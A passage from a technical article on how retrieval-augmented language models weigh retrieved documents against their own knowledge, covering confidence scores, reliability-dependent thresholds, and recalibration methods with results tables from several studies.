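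This fall shows only that there is a conflict. Suppose the model had instead answered "Boston" seven times, "Philadelphia" twice and "Chicago" once from memory. With the *correct* document, there would then be eleven answers of "Chicago", seven of "Boston" and two of "Philadelphia", and again only 77 pairs would agree. A low score can therefore mean that either the document or the model's memory is wrong.

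Yuan and colleagues tested CRUX on five sets of questions about supplied passages. Its AUROC was between 89% and 96% for Llama-3-8B and between 75% and 91% for Qwen-14B. It beat six other methods in all ten comparisons, by margins of less than 0.1 to 11.7 points. On a set of educational questions, entropy reduction alone had an AUROC of 76.3% with Llama-3-8B, and adding unified consistency raised it to 95.7%. Yuan and colleagues attribute such gains to questions the model can already answer from memory, where the document can change little.

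These AUROCs are far above the 49% to 58% for Llama-3-8B's context confidence in the main test. CRUX is a more elaborate score, but it was also tested on a different task. Yuan and colleagues assumed that the passage was informative and kept only questions that the model could answer from it, so a faithful answer was nearly always correct. Measuring whether a model has understood a passage seems quite feasible, but the hard part is deciding whether to believe the passage. Yuan and colleagues leave the reliability of retrieved sources to future work.

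### Misleading passages can make wrong answers more confident

In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) tested whether a model becomes less confident when a document contradicts what it learned in training. They used three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, with 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 2,000 from HotpotQA, which often require combining facts from several passages. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the supporting passages to contain plausible errors.

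Each model answered every question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the misleading one. Zhou and colleagues then selected the questions that a model answered correctly more than 60% of the time without a passage but less than 40% of the time with the misleading one.

On these questions, all three models were less uncertain about their wrong answers than they had been about their right ones. The effect was largest for Gemma3-12B and smallest for Fanar1-9b. Correct passages also lowered uncertainty on questions the models had previously got wrong. A model given a passage can therefore have low uncertainty whether the passage corrected a mistake or introduced one.

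The study measures uncertainty using *logits*, the raw scores that a model computes for each token before turning them into probabilities, rather than sequence probability. Uncertainty falls as the highest logits rise. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B was asked who the president of the United States was and began its answer with "Joe", which had a logit of 30.62, compared with 25.87 for the next-highest-scoring token. If the few tokens listed in the example were the only options, "Joe" would have a probability of about 98%. Given the false statement that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model began with "Ol", which had a logit of 45.28, compared with 32.04 for the next-highest-scoring token. Under the same assumption, "Ol" would have a probability of over 99.99%.

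Zhou and colleagues' choice of questions may exaggerate the effect. They looked at cases in which the misleading passage changed the model's answers from mostly right to mostly wrong, so these are the passages that influenced the model most. Uncertainty might rise on questions where the model resisted the passage or alternated between the two answers. But the selected cases are the ones that a rule for choosing between the answers needs to catch.

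Zhou and colleagues also tested confidence scores on TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 77% to 81%, close to the internal confidence figures from Huang and colleagues. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the AUROC was only 55% to 60%. The score therefore ranks answers well on trivia but not on subjects that many people get wrong.

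A model's confidence in the answer it gives without a document can still be useful when the documents come from actual retrieval. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Qwen3-4B first answered without retrieved text, and the system searched only if the model's confidence was below 0.1, which happened for 25% of the questions. Accuracy rose by 9.1 points, about half of the 17.8 points gained by searching for every question. Searching for a random quarter of the questions would be expected to give only a quarter of the 17.8-point gain.

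### Irrelevant text can raise confidence too

Retrieval systems usually supply several passages at once, and some of them don't help. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026, *NAACL*) studied the confidence that models state in words in this setting. They gave four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters the top three Wikipedia passages from one of two search methods and tested them on four question sets. Average ECE ranged from 42% to 58% across models and search methods, and average AUROC ranged from 47% to 67%.

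Much of this calibration error comes from low accuracy. On Bamboogle, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, one model had an ECE of 77%, which an overconfident model can reach only if it gets at most 23% of its answers right. As with the 100 documents above, the same stated confidence would be better calibrated if retrieval improved. The AUROCs are harder to excuse, since the questions here weren't paired and the models could have scored higher by being less confident on hard ones.

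In a controlled version, Liu and colleagues gave two of the models one passage with the right answer and added two unhelpful passages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the unhelpful ones, which were of three kinds:

- *Counterfactual* passages support a wrong answer. They did the most damage to calibration. Average confidence stayed about the same as with the right passage alone, even though the passages now contradicted each other. AUROC fell by 9.1% for Llama-3.1-8B and 16.1% for a DeepSeek model based on Llama.
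- *Relevant* passages cover the subject but don't contain the answer. Average confidence rose, and AUROC fell by 4.6% and 10.7%.
- *Irrelevant* passages have nothing to do with the question. Confidence rose here too, and AUROC fell by 8.6% and 15.7%.

These are stated percentages, so copying a likely token can't fully explain them. The models may treat the amount of text as evidence in itself. Self-evaluation didn't solve the problem either. With noisy passages, P(True) had an average AUROC between 43% and 59%. GPT-4o's good results with ContextEval may therefore not hold for small models given several passages.

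Liu and colleagues tried to make confidence depend on the quality of the passages. They wanted a model to ignore irrelevant passages, and to fall back on its own answer and confidence when passages contradict each other or none helps. The table compares three ways of doing this against an ordinary request for a confidence score, with results averaged over the four models and four question sets.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
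|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 40.5 | 66.2 |
| Prompt that states the desired behaviour | 35.0 | 63.8 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence scores only | 40.6 | 64.6 |
| Fine-tuning that also includes judgements of the passages | 29.6 | 73.0 |

The prompt improved calibration but made ranking slightly worse, which could happen if the models lowered their confidence without identifying the bad answers. Fine-tuning on confidence scores alone improved neither. Only the version that also taught the models to judge each passage improved both, using about 2,000 examples. An ECE of almost 30% is still poor, and the experiments covered only small models and short answers.

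Adding unrelated text to the prompt can make a model more confident in reasoning it has already written. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) had Qwen3-32B solve mathematics problems and removed the last 64 tokens of its reasoning. They then asked the model for its confidence in each partial solution, with and without unrelated text in the prompt. The model gave the highest possible confidence to 62.0% of the solutions when no text was added. This share rose to 68.0% with 128 tokens of unrelated text and to 90.4% with about 16,000 tokens from Shakespeare's plays.

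The solutions were identical in every condition, so the added text gave the model no reason to trust them more. The added text also made the model check its work less. When Rodionov and colleagues let the model continue from unfinished reasoning, it stopped within 64 tokens in 46% of cases with the long text and 21% without it. In a separate test on olympiad problems, long irrelevant text lowered the accuracy of five newer models by 2.5 to 9.8 points.

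If retrieved documents have a similar effect on sequence probability, the extra text alone could raise the context confidence and bias token probability correction towards the document. Rodionov and colleagues measured stated confidence on mathematics problems, so this remains untested for short factual answers. A developer could test it by adding an irrelevant passage to questions the model answers from memory and measuring whether the probability of the same answer rises.

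## How high the threshold should be, given how often documents are right

Whether the default threshold of 50% is good depends on the document reliability rate, the share of documents whose answer is right. This rate was r in the earlier formula and is π from here on, to match Pham Van and Tran's notation.

### The best threshold equals the document reliability rate

Suppose a model gives its internal answer with confidence c, and the document states a different answer. Three assumptions make the choice simple:

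- The confidence is calibrated, so the internal answer is right with probability c.
- The document is right with probability π, independently of the model.
- The question has one right answer, and a mistake costs the same whichever source it came from.

The four cases then have these probabilities, worked out for a confidence of 80%:

| Case | Probability | π = 0.5 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | cπ | 40% | 72% |
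| Only the internal answer right | c(1 − π) | 40% | 8% |
| Only the context answer right | (1 − c)π | 10% | 18% |
| Both wrong | (1 − c)(1 − π) | 10% | 2% |

A conflict rules out the first case. By Bayes' rule, the probability that each answer is right, given a conflict, is the probability in its row of the table divided by the probability of a conflict. The divisor is the same for both answers, so the rule should keep the internal answer when c(1 − π) > (1 − c)π. Multiplying out gives c − cπ > π − cπ, which simplifies to c > π.

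The best confidence threshold for keeping the model's own answer is π, the share of documents that are right. If half the documents are right and the model is 80% confident, the rule should keep the model's answer, because the chance that the model is right and the document is wrong is 40%, while the chance of the reverse is 10%. If 90% of the documents are right, the rule should take the document's answer at the same confidence, because those chances become 8% and 18%.

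The default of 50% therefore suits the test by Huang and colleagues, whose paired design makes half the documents wrong at every confidence level.

How much a badly placed threshold costs depends on how the model's confidence is spread. Suppose it is calibrated and spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so that the model alone is right half the time. A threshold t then gives an accuracy of (1 − t²)/2 + tπ:

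| Share of documents that are right | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of π | Always following the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| 75% | 75.0% | 78.1% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 82.5% | 90.5% | 90.0% |

When 90% of the documents are right, the default threshold does 7.5 points worse than always following the document. Even the best threshold does only half a point better than always following it.

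The published scores show the same effect. If we weight each method's accuracy with right and wrong documents by how common each kind is, InternalConf at 50% ties with the ordinary prompt on GPT-4o when about 84% of documents are right. The tie comes at about 78% for GPT-4o mini and 65% for Llama-3-8B. Above those rates, the ordinary prompt is more accurate.

### What changes when an assumption fails

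If the confidence isn't calibrated, the threshold should be the confidence score at which the model's actual accuracy equals π. Suppose answers with 80% confidence are right only 60% of the time and documents are right 70% of the time. A threshold of 70% would keep those answers even though the documents are right more often. GPT-4o's overconfidence about drug doses is an example.

Documents may also be more reliable on some subjects than others. Suppose they are right 95% of the time on famous subjects, 60% on obscure ones and 80% overall. With a threshold of 80%, the rule keeps an answer with 90% confidence about a famous subject, even though the document is more likely to be right, and discards one with 70% confidence about an obscure subject, even though the document is less likely to be right. Using a separate π for each kind of question fixes this. The derivation needs only that π doesn't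 vary with the model's confidence, because cases where both answers are right cancel out.

A subtler mistake is to measure π on conflicts alone. In the table for 80% confidence and π = 0.9, the document is right in 18 of every 26 conflicts where one of the two answers is right, or 69%. A developer who set the threshold to 69% would wrongly keep the internal answer. The model's accuracy already affects which cases become conflicts, so using the document's accuracy on those conflicts as the threshold counts the model's accuracy twice.

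If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, and declining to answer does neither, a system should answer only when its best candidate is more likely right than wrong. With c and π both at 80%, only the model is right 16% of the time, only the document is right 16% of the time, and both are wrong 4% of the time. If two wrong answers never coincide, each candidate in a conflict has a 16/36, or 44%, chance of being right, so the system should decline.

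### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

Pham Van and Tran extend this reasoning from thresholds to every rule that ignores π. They give a right answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and a refusal 0, and argue as follows:

1. Two uses of a system differ only in π. Among right documents, the questions, answers and confidence signals have the same distribution in both uses, and likewise among wrong ones. This is the *label-shift assumption*.
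2. A fixed rule therefore has one average score with right documents, S(1), and one with wrong documents, S(0), and both stay the same from use to use.
3. Its overall score is πS(1) + (1 − π)S(0), which is a straight line in π.
4. The best attainable score at each π is the height of the highest such line. The upper edge of a set of straight lines is convex, meaning that it is straight or bends upwards.
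5. A rule that is best at one value of π therefore falls below the edge at any value where another rule scores higher.

The evenly spread example shows this geometry, with accuracy as the score. A threshold of 50% gives the line 0.375 + 0.5π, and the best threshold for each π gives the curve 0.5 + π²/2. The line touches the curve at π = 0.5 and is (π − 0.5)²/2 below it elsewhere.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it doesn't specify the size of the loss. In this example, the loss is only half a percentage point when the threshold is 10 points away from π, and 8 percentage points when it is 40 points away. The argument counts against using the same threshold everywhere, but not against rule-based confidence reasoning if the developer sets the threshold to π for each use.

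The label-shift assumption is the one most likely to fail. Two collections can each be 80% right, one with absurd errors and the other with plausible ones. A model asked to judge the documents will reject more of the absurd errors, so ContextEval will have a different S(0) in each collection. InternalConf is less affected because its choice doesn't depend on the document, but its S(0) still changes if the errors in one collection are on subjects the model knows less about.

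### Disagreement doesn't show which side is right

One way to avoid choosing π in advance is to adjust the document's influence according to how much it disagrees with the model. AdaCAD, a method that Pham Van and Tran examine, compares the model's next-token probabilities with and without the document, then pushes the output further in the direction the document moved them. The push is stronger when the two sets of probabilities differ more, as measured by the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which is zero for identical distributions and about 0.69 for distributions with no overlap.

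The divergence is symmetric, so exchanging the two distributions leaves it unchanged. Suppose a model gives Chicago 90% and Philadelphia 10% from memory, and a false document reverses those figures. The divergence is 0.37. If the model instead gives Philadelphia 90% and Chicago 10% from memory, and a true document reverses those figures, the divergence is again 0.37. AdaCAD therefore pushes the answer equally hard towards the document in both cases, although only the second document is right.

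Symmetry alone doesn't prove that the divergence is useless, since false documents might happen to produce larger divergences than true ones. The formal result therefore also assumes that, among conflicts, the divergence is statistically independent of which source is right. Pham Van and Tran tested part of this assumption with Llama-3.1-8B. When the document was wrong, the average divergence at the first word of the answer was 0.375 if the model could answer the question on its own and 0.367 if it could not, and the difference was within the margin of error. That comparison leaves out conflicts in which the document is right and the model is wrong, which the assumption also covers.

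When given wrong documents, Llama wrongly answered 19.9% of the 267 questions it could answer alone with the ordinary prompt, and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Most of the increase came from questions it had refused to answer with the ordinary prompt. With right documents, AdaCAD had the highest score of any method tested on Llama.

### The same questions with changed documents

These results come from GRACE, a test Pham Van and Tran built from questions about Wikidata, a public database of facts. Each question comes with a small set of facts in four versions: the original set, one with a link to the answer missing, one with a wrong answer in place of the right one, and one with both answers. For the question of who wrote *The Double Helix*, the wrong version names Vladimir Lenin instead of James Watson. The model's own knowledge is the same in all four, so any change in the score comes from the supplied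 facts.

The main experiments use 675 questions, or 2,700 question-and-context pairs, with thirteen existing methods on Llama-3.1-8B and nine of them on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. They include:

- *Plain reader*: a single prompt that allows the model to use both sources.
- *USC*: samples several answers and has the model pick the most consistent one.
- *Astute RAG*: has the model write a passage from memory and weigh it against the retrieved ones. Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Astute RAG*.
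- *GenRead*: answers from a passage the model writes itself and never uses the document.

The table gives the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, first with the original facts and then with the wrong answer substituted:

| Method | Qwen: right / wrong facts | Llama: right / wrong facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reader | 70.5 / −63.9 | 55.7 / −19.1 |
| USC | 71.6 / −56.9 | 61.8 / −35.6 |
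| AdaCAD | not tested | 66.8 / −61.5 |
| Astute RAG | 40.1 / −8.4 | 21.5 / −8.9 |
| GenRead | 1.2 / −1.5 | −6.2 / −6.2 |
| Pham Van and Tran's system | 64.3 / 17.9 | 57.6 / −4.1 |

No existing method does well both when the document is right and when it is wrong. Each method's overall accuracy is linear in π, the share of documents that are right, so the best choice depends on π. With Qwen, Astute RAG beats USC until about 61% of the documents are right, and USC is ahead after that.

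### A system that takes π as an input

The system in the last row needs about a dozen model calls per question and works in four steps.

1. The model reads the question and the supplied facts and writes short notes from its own knowledge. Each note confirms, contradicts or adds to the facts. It does this six times, because a model tends to repeat what it knows and vary what it guesses.
2. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true and turns it into a phrase such as "I am confident" or "I believe".
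3. The model reads the facts and the notes, and reports separately what each source supports.
4. A trained classifier, the *selector*, gives each candidate answer a probability of being right. The user states π, and the system adjusts the probability of candidates from the document. It then returns the most probable candidate if its probability is above one half, and otherwise declines to answer.

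The adjustment in the last step multiplies the candidate's odds by the odds of the stated π and divides the result by the odds of the π in the selector's training data. Pham Van and Tran take that training π to be 0.25. A candidate at 60% has odds of 1.5. If the user states π = 0.5, the odds triple to 4.5, which is a probability of 82%. If the user states π = 0.1, the odds fall to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

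With π set to 0.25, the system scored 45.3 over all four versions of the facts with Qwen, compared with 29.4 for USC, the best existing method. With Llama it scored 35.0, compared with 27.5 for the plain reader. Pham Van and Tran developed the system on this test and treat the scores as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere.

Most of that gain comes from the notes. Removing them lowers the scores by 21.7 and 14.4 points, to about the plain reader's level with Qwen and below it with Llama. The stated π matters much less here, since any value between 0.1 and 0.5 gives an overall score within two points of the best.

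A second experiment mixed right and wrong facts in different proportions and set π to the true share each time. The system beat or tied the best existing method at every mix. But the published figures also allow a comparison with the same system left at π = 0.25. For Qwen, rounded to whole points:

| Share of right facts | Best existing method | System, π set to the true share | System, π left at 0.25 |
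|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 24 | 23 |
| 25% | 4 | 30 | 30 |
| 50% | 16 | 37 | 41 |
| 75% | 39 | 51 | 53 |
| 90% | 59 | 62 | 60 |
| 99% | 70 | 72 | 64 |

Stating the true share of right facts helps at the extremes, raising the score by 8 points when 99% of the facts are right, but lowers it by 4 points at an even split. Llama shows the same loss. The likely cause is the share of 0.25 used in training. One version in four of each GRACE question had only right facts, but one in four had only the wrong answer, so the selector learned from equal numbers of each. Its setting of 0.25 may already suit an even split, in which case raising it to 0.5 overcorrects. The experiment supports adjusting for the reliability of the documents, but gives less support to the claim that this particular adjustment is exact.

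### Where the system fails

Pham Van and Tran froze the system and recorded their predictions before testing it on two other datasets. On ClashEval, where 89% of the documents in their version were altered, the selector was badly calibrated. With Llama, it gave its answers an average probability of 49%, but only 18% were right. Setting π to the true share of unaltered documents, about 11%, reduced the calibration error only from 35% to 31%. On GRACE, the error was 3% to 5% for the two models. The selector had learned from database facts, whereas the ClashEval documents are prose.

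With Llama, the system scored −29.1, still 11 points better than the plain reader, but GenRead scored −9.5 by ignoring the documents and declining to answer 62% of the questions. With Qwen, the system tied with Astute RAG and would have been ahead if at least a quarter of the documents had been unaltered.

The other set consisted of 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law. Qwen answered 60% of them wrongly from memory, and the system scored 2.0 against 11.4 for the plain reader. Raising π to 0.99 brought it to 8.8. This agrees with the threshold rule, because a model with little knowledge of a subject rarely has an accuracy above π. (With Llama the test shows little, since the plain reader's prompt never got an answer beginning with "yes" or "no".)

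Outdated or consistently wrong memories are also a problem. On GRACE questions about owners, chief executives and similar facts, the system with Qwen scored 16 points lower than the plain reader when the supplied facts were right. Repetition can't expose an error that the model makes every time. For example, all six sets of notes named the wrong doctoral adviser for Richard Dawkins.

### How often retrieved documents are right

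Without a stated π, current models tend to act as if it were close to 1. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, put one false sentence before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models had first given their own answer in the conversation, the rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Following almost every document makes sense for a checked manual, but measurements of web search suggest a lower π.

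The most direct estimate of how often documents are right comes from Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers*. They took 12,165 yes-or-no questions from Chinese search logs and recorded the first result that gave a definite answer on Baidu, Bing and Sogou. Across these search engines and six AI systems, between 73% and 79% of definite answers were right. Some of the errors may be labelling mistakes, because the language models that labelled the search results agreed with human annotators on only 80% of a sample.

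The search engines were right on more than 88% of questions whose true answer was yes, but on only 32% to 45% of those whose true answer was no. A system doesn't know the true answer, so it needs to know how often a page is right when it *states* yes and when it states no. About 69% of the questions had a true answer of yes. If we take the search engines' accuracy as roughly 88% on these and 40% on the rest, a page stating yes is right about 76% of the time and a page stating no about 60%. The best threshold would differ by 16 percentage points between the two kinds of page.

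Other studies count conflicts, which are easier to find than errors. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, had people read up to ten Google results for each of 1,510 unambiguous questions. The results supported more than one answer for about 25% of the questions, with 2.47 answers on average. Yizhen Yuan and colleagues (2026), whom Pham Van and Tran cite, found contradicting web paragraphs for 57% of questions.

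Neither figure gives π, because a conflict doesn't show how many of the pages are wrong, and pages that agree can all be wrong. Pages can also differ without any of them being wrong. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) describes search results about Toyota's history that differ because they refer to different events, such as the founding of separate divisions and the first car releases.

Counting only the passages that contain the right answer gives too low a value for π. Wang, Wan and colleagues collected ten Google results for each of 1,000 questions, and about 70% of the passages did not directly contain the answer. Many of these were probably irrelevant rather than false, since models' answers with and without retrieval conflicted less often when no passage contained the answer than when one of the ten did. A passage with no answer isn't a wrong document in the sense used here, so π is not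 30%.

By their figures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers with and without retrieval conflicted on 19.2% of questions. The answer from memory was right in 47.4% of those conflicts, and the answer with retrieval was right in the other 52.6%. As shares of all questions, that is 9.1% and 10.1%, so answers with retrieval were right only about one percentage point more often overall. For that model and those questions, the best threshold would have been close to the model's own average accuracy.

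Pham Van and Tran suggest a π of 0.25 for unverified documents, 0.5 for mostly reliable ones, and 0.9 or more for curated collections and for laws, prices and company policies. The two lower values are settings for their selector and make poor thresholds for InternalConf, because a mostly reliable collection has a π above 0.5 by definition, and even the first results in the Chinese study were right well over half the time.

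A developer can estimate π by checking a sample of the answers the model takes from documents. If 80 out of 100 are right, the true rate is probably between about 71% and 87%. In the example with evenly spread confidence, an error of 9 points in the threshold lowers accuracy by only 0.4 points, so a small sample is enough. The sample should include questions on which the model's own answer and the document's agree, and separate samples are worthwhile for subjects where the documents are likely to differ in quality.

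## Tuning and recalibrating the rules on labelled questions

A developer can adjust a rule before using it by testing it on a *calibration set*, a sample of questions like those the system will get. Huang and colleagues set aside 100 questions for most of their six question sets, 75 for FreshQA and 50 for RedditQA, and gave each question a correct and a wrong document. They tried moving the threshold, correcting the confidence score, and comparing percentiles instead of probabilities. The first two require the right answers to the calibration questions, while comparing percentiles requires only the models' scores.

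### Tuning the threshold

To tune InternalConf, the program records the internal answer, its confidence and both context answers for every calibration question. It then computes the situated faithfulness score at each possible threshold and keeps the threshold with the highest score. This takes no further model calls, because the threshold only changes which recorded answer the rule returns. Raising the threshold improves the score as long as most of the newly dropped internal answers are wrong, so this search finds by counting the theoretical threshold for documents that are correct half the time.

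The table gives average scores over the six sets. The last row uses whichever scored better on each set, ignoring documents or using the ordinary prompt.

| Rule | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternalConf, 50% → tuned | 74.3 → 75.6 | 66.9 → 67.8 | 58.7 → 60.6 |
| ContextConf, 50% → tuned | 62.1 → 66.5 | 53.2 → 53.7 | 50.0 → 51.2 |
| Better simple policy | 73.4 | 63.8 | 58.1 |

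Tuned InternalConf beats the simple policy by 2.2, 4.0 and 2.5 points, and both sides now use labelled questions.

For both GPT models, tuning improves only the ClashEval score, and the average over the other five sets falls slightly. GPT-4o's ClashEval score rises from 51.1 to 60.1. With the tuned rule, it answers 60 more of the 300 questions correctly when the documents are correct and 6 fewer when they are wrong. Llama-3-8B's gains are spread over more sets, and the largest are 4.5 points on FreshQA and 4.0 on PopQA. Tuning helps self-consistency even more than sequence probability.

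ContextConf improves most with GPT-4o but still scores below the 70.8 that GPT-4o gets without documents. On TriviaQA, tuning raises it from 68.8 to 77.5. A threshold above every context score would make the rule ignore all documents and score 90.7, so the tuned threshold is much worse than the best one. Many context answers may have a probability so close to 100% that no threshold in the search rejected them.

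### Each question set needs its own threshold

Huang and colleagues also varied InternalConf's threshold from 0 to 1 with GPT-4o mini and found that no single value was best for every dataset. On ClashEval, tuning raises accuracy with correct documents from 64.6% to 75.6%, so the tuned rule must use documents more often. On PopQA, tuning slightly lowers that accuracy, from 84.0% to 83.6%, and raises accuracy with wrong documents from 50.0% to 51.0%, so the rule keeps a few more internal answers there.

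This can happen because calibration varies by subject. GPT-4o, for example, is overconfident about names and underconfident about Olympic records. A developer whose users ask about several subjects would need labelled questions for each, plus a way to recognise the subject of a new question.

Small calibration sets also make the chosen threshold unreliable. On NaturalQA, tuning lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 66.7 to 64.8. A search that includes the 50% threshold can't select one that scores lower on the calibration questions, so the drop must come from differences between those 100 questions and the test questions. Only answers with confidence near the threshold help set it, and a sample of 100 may contain few of them.

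The calibration set must also have the same share of correct documents as the collection the system will use. Here, half the documents are wrong in both the calibration set and the test. For a collection in which 90% are correct, the developer can reuse the recorded answers but should choose the threshold by weighting accuracy with correct documents by 0.9 and accuracy with wrong documents by 0.1.

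### Recalibrating the score with isotonic regression

A developer can replace each confidence score with the actual accuracy of answers with that score, instead of moving the threshold. *Isotonic regression* does this with a step function that never goes down as confidence rises. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) traces the method's use for recalibrating classifiers to Zadrozny and Elkan in 2002, and lists having no settings to tune as one of the method's advantages.

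Here is an invented calibration set of eight internal answers:

| Confidence | Answer | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | wrong | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 0% |
| 55% | right | 33% |
| 60% | wrong | 33% |
| 70% | wrong | 33% |
| 80% | right | 100% |
| 90% | right | 100% |
| 95% | right | 100% |

The program sorts the answers by confidence and starts by assigning 100% to each right answer and 0% to each wrong one. The answer at 55% confidence then has a higher value than the one at 60%, but the function may not go down. The program therefore merges the two and assigns each the average, 50%. The answer at 70% confidence still has a lower value, 0%, so the program adds it to the group, and the average becomes 33%. After that, the values never fall as confidence rises.

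With the original scores and a 50% threshold, InternalConf keeps six answers, two of them wrong. With the new scores, it keeps only the three highest-scoring answers, all of them right. If the model reads documents perfectly, the situated faithfulness score on these questions rises from 62.5% to 68.8%. But a 75% threshold on the original scores would have kept the same three answers.

Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses the order of two answers, so any threshold on the recalibrated scores keeps the same answers as some threshold on the original scores. Recalibrating this way therefore can't do better than the best threshold on the original scores.

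The next table shows what it did for Llama-3-8B. The last column gives the tuned threshold's score for comparison.

| Question set | ECE | AUROC | InternalConf score | Tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 13.6 → 6.8 | 78.6 → 78.1 | 73.8 → 71.7 | 73.8 |
| PopQA | 23.9 → 5.9 | 80.5 → 80.0 | 58.5 → 62.5 | 62.5 |
| NaturalQA | 24.2 → 2.6 | 70.2 → 69.3 | 51.3 → 53.5 | 53.0 |
| FreshQA | 24.4 → 8.4 | 76.2 → 76.2 | 46.5 → 51.0 | 51.0 |
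| RedditQA | 18.4 → 11.0 | 66.8 → 66.7 | 77.3 → 76.7 | 76.7 |
| ClashEval | 23.6 → 3.7 | 74.7 → 73.4 | 44.7 → 49.7 | 46.5 |
| Average | 21.4 → 6.4 | 74.5 → 74.0 | 58.7 → 60.8 | 60.6 |

On PopQA, FreshQA and RedditQA, recalibration and tuning give identical accuracies with both correct and wrong documents, so their thresholds are probably equivalent. The overall difference of 0.2 points, most of which comes from ClashEval, is too small to favour either method. On ClashEval, the recalibrated rule follows the document almost every time, which is sensible because Llama-3-8B answers so few of those questions correctly on its own.

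Recalibration still has the advantage of needing only questions and correct answers, not documents, because it deals only with the model's internal answers. If the share of correct documents later changes, the developer can move the threshold to the new share without collecting more labels.

### Why a lower calibration error need not improve the choice

The average ECE fell by more than two thirds, but the score rose by only about two points. AUROC barely changed because it depends only on how the answers rank by confidence. The small losses in AUROC come from ties, since a right answer that used to rank above a wrong one may now have the same confidence.

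Newer studies of other tasks show the same pattern. In *What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (2026), a study of language models that deliberate in groups, isotonic regression cut the ECE from 27.8% to 0.8%, but AUROC barely changed, going from 72.1% to 72.0%. *Pinocchio* (2026), which trains a separate model to estimate confidence, found that recalibration also worked in subject areas missing from the training data, but didn't restore the ranking ability lost in those areas.

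The extreme case is the flat score described earlier, which gives every answer 50% confidence when half of them are right. *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) reports a similar case. GPT-4o mini, shown a few examples in its prompt, classified support tickets and stated 100% confidence every time, though only 45.9% of its answers were right. Isotonic regression changed every score to 48.0%, and the AUROC stayed at 50%. If InternalConf used such a score with a 50% threshold, recalibration would switch it from keeping every internal answer to keeping none.

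A confidence score that ranks answers well can also lead to worse choices after recalibration, as happened on TriviaQA. Llama-3-8B's ECE halved, from 13.6% to 6.8%, but InternalConf's overall score fell from 73.8 to 71.7. Accuracy dropped from 83.0% to 76.3% with correct documents and rose from 64.6% to 67.0% with wrong ones. The recalibrated rule therefore kept more of the model's own answers, as if the threshold had been lowered.

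On 300 questions, recalibration made the rule lose about 20 with correct documents, where it newly kept a wrong internal answer, and gain about 7 with wrong documents, where it newly kept a right one. Only about a quarter of these roughly 27 answers were right, although recalibration had put all of them above 50%. ECE still improved because it averages errors over every level of confidence, and the improvement elsewhere outweighed this error. The rule's choices depend only on which side of the threshold each answer falls. Correcting a score from 99% to 90% lowers the ECE without changing any choice, while a small error around 50% can change many.

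### Comparing percentiles instead of probabilities

In the invented example about Richard Daley, token probability correction wrongly returned the document's "Philadelphia" because the context confidence (95%) was higher than the internal confidence (80%). Wu and colleagues proposed comparing percentiles instead, to allow for the different scales of the two scores. If 80% is at the 65th percentile of the model's internal confidences and 95% is at only the 40th percentile of its context confidences, the percentile version keeps the model's "Chicago".

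They tested both versions on ClashEval cases where exactly one source was right. Each entry below gives three percentages of all these cases, in the order no correction, raw probabilities, percentiles.

| Model | Right answers | Wrongly followed the document | Wrongly kept the internal answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.5 → 69.3 → 75.4 | 30.4 → 19.4 → 10.7 | 2.1 → 4.3 → 8.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.9 → 59.6 → 70.1 | 31.3 → 25.3 → 11.0 | 2.8 → 5.6 → 14.7 |
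| Llama-3 | 50.0 → 55.6 → 64.9 | 26.4 → 23.5 → 11.1 | 2.1 → 4.6 → 18.8 |

Percentiles gave the best accuracy for all three models. Using internal answers more often doesn't fully explain the gain. Randomly replacing GPT-4o's final answers with internal ones, until the share wrongly kept was also 8.5%, gave an accuracy of only 57.5%.

But the side effect is larger than it looks, because the published rates imply that only the document was right in half of all cases. Among these cases, the share of wrongly kept internal answers rose from about 4% without correction to 17% with it for GPT-4o, and from 4% to 38% for Llama-3. This would be a serious loss if most documents were reliable. For Llama-3, the two kinds of wrong choice combined were slightly more common with percentiles than with raw probabilities. Its accuracy still rose because it gave fewer answers that matched neither source.

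Huang and colleagues then tried percentiles on all six sets. These are the situated faithfulness scores with raw probabilities and with percentiles:

| Question set | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 83.0 → 78.2 | 58.8 → 73.3 | 58.5 → 76.4 |
| FreshQA | 63.4 → 61.0 | 55.7 → 54.0 | 46.5 → 45.5 |
| ClashEval | 58.0 → 53.4 | 51.5 → 45.4 | 47.1 → 39.4 |
| TriviaQA | 84.8 → 72.4 | 67.2 → 70.4 | 60.1 → 60.5 |
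| PopQA | 81.7 → 73.0 | 56.4 → 61.7 | 57.4 → 61.0 |
| NaturalQA | 67.2 → 66.0 | 60.7 → 62.0 | 51.2 → 53.5 |
| Average | 73.0 → 67.3 | 58.4 → 61.1 | 53.5 → 56.0 |

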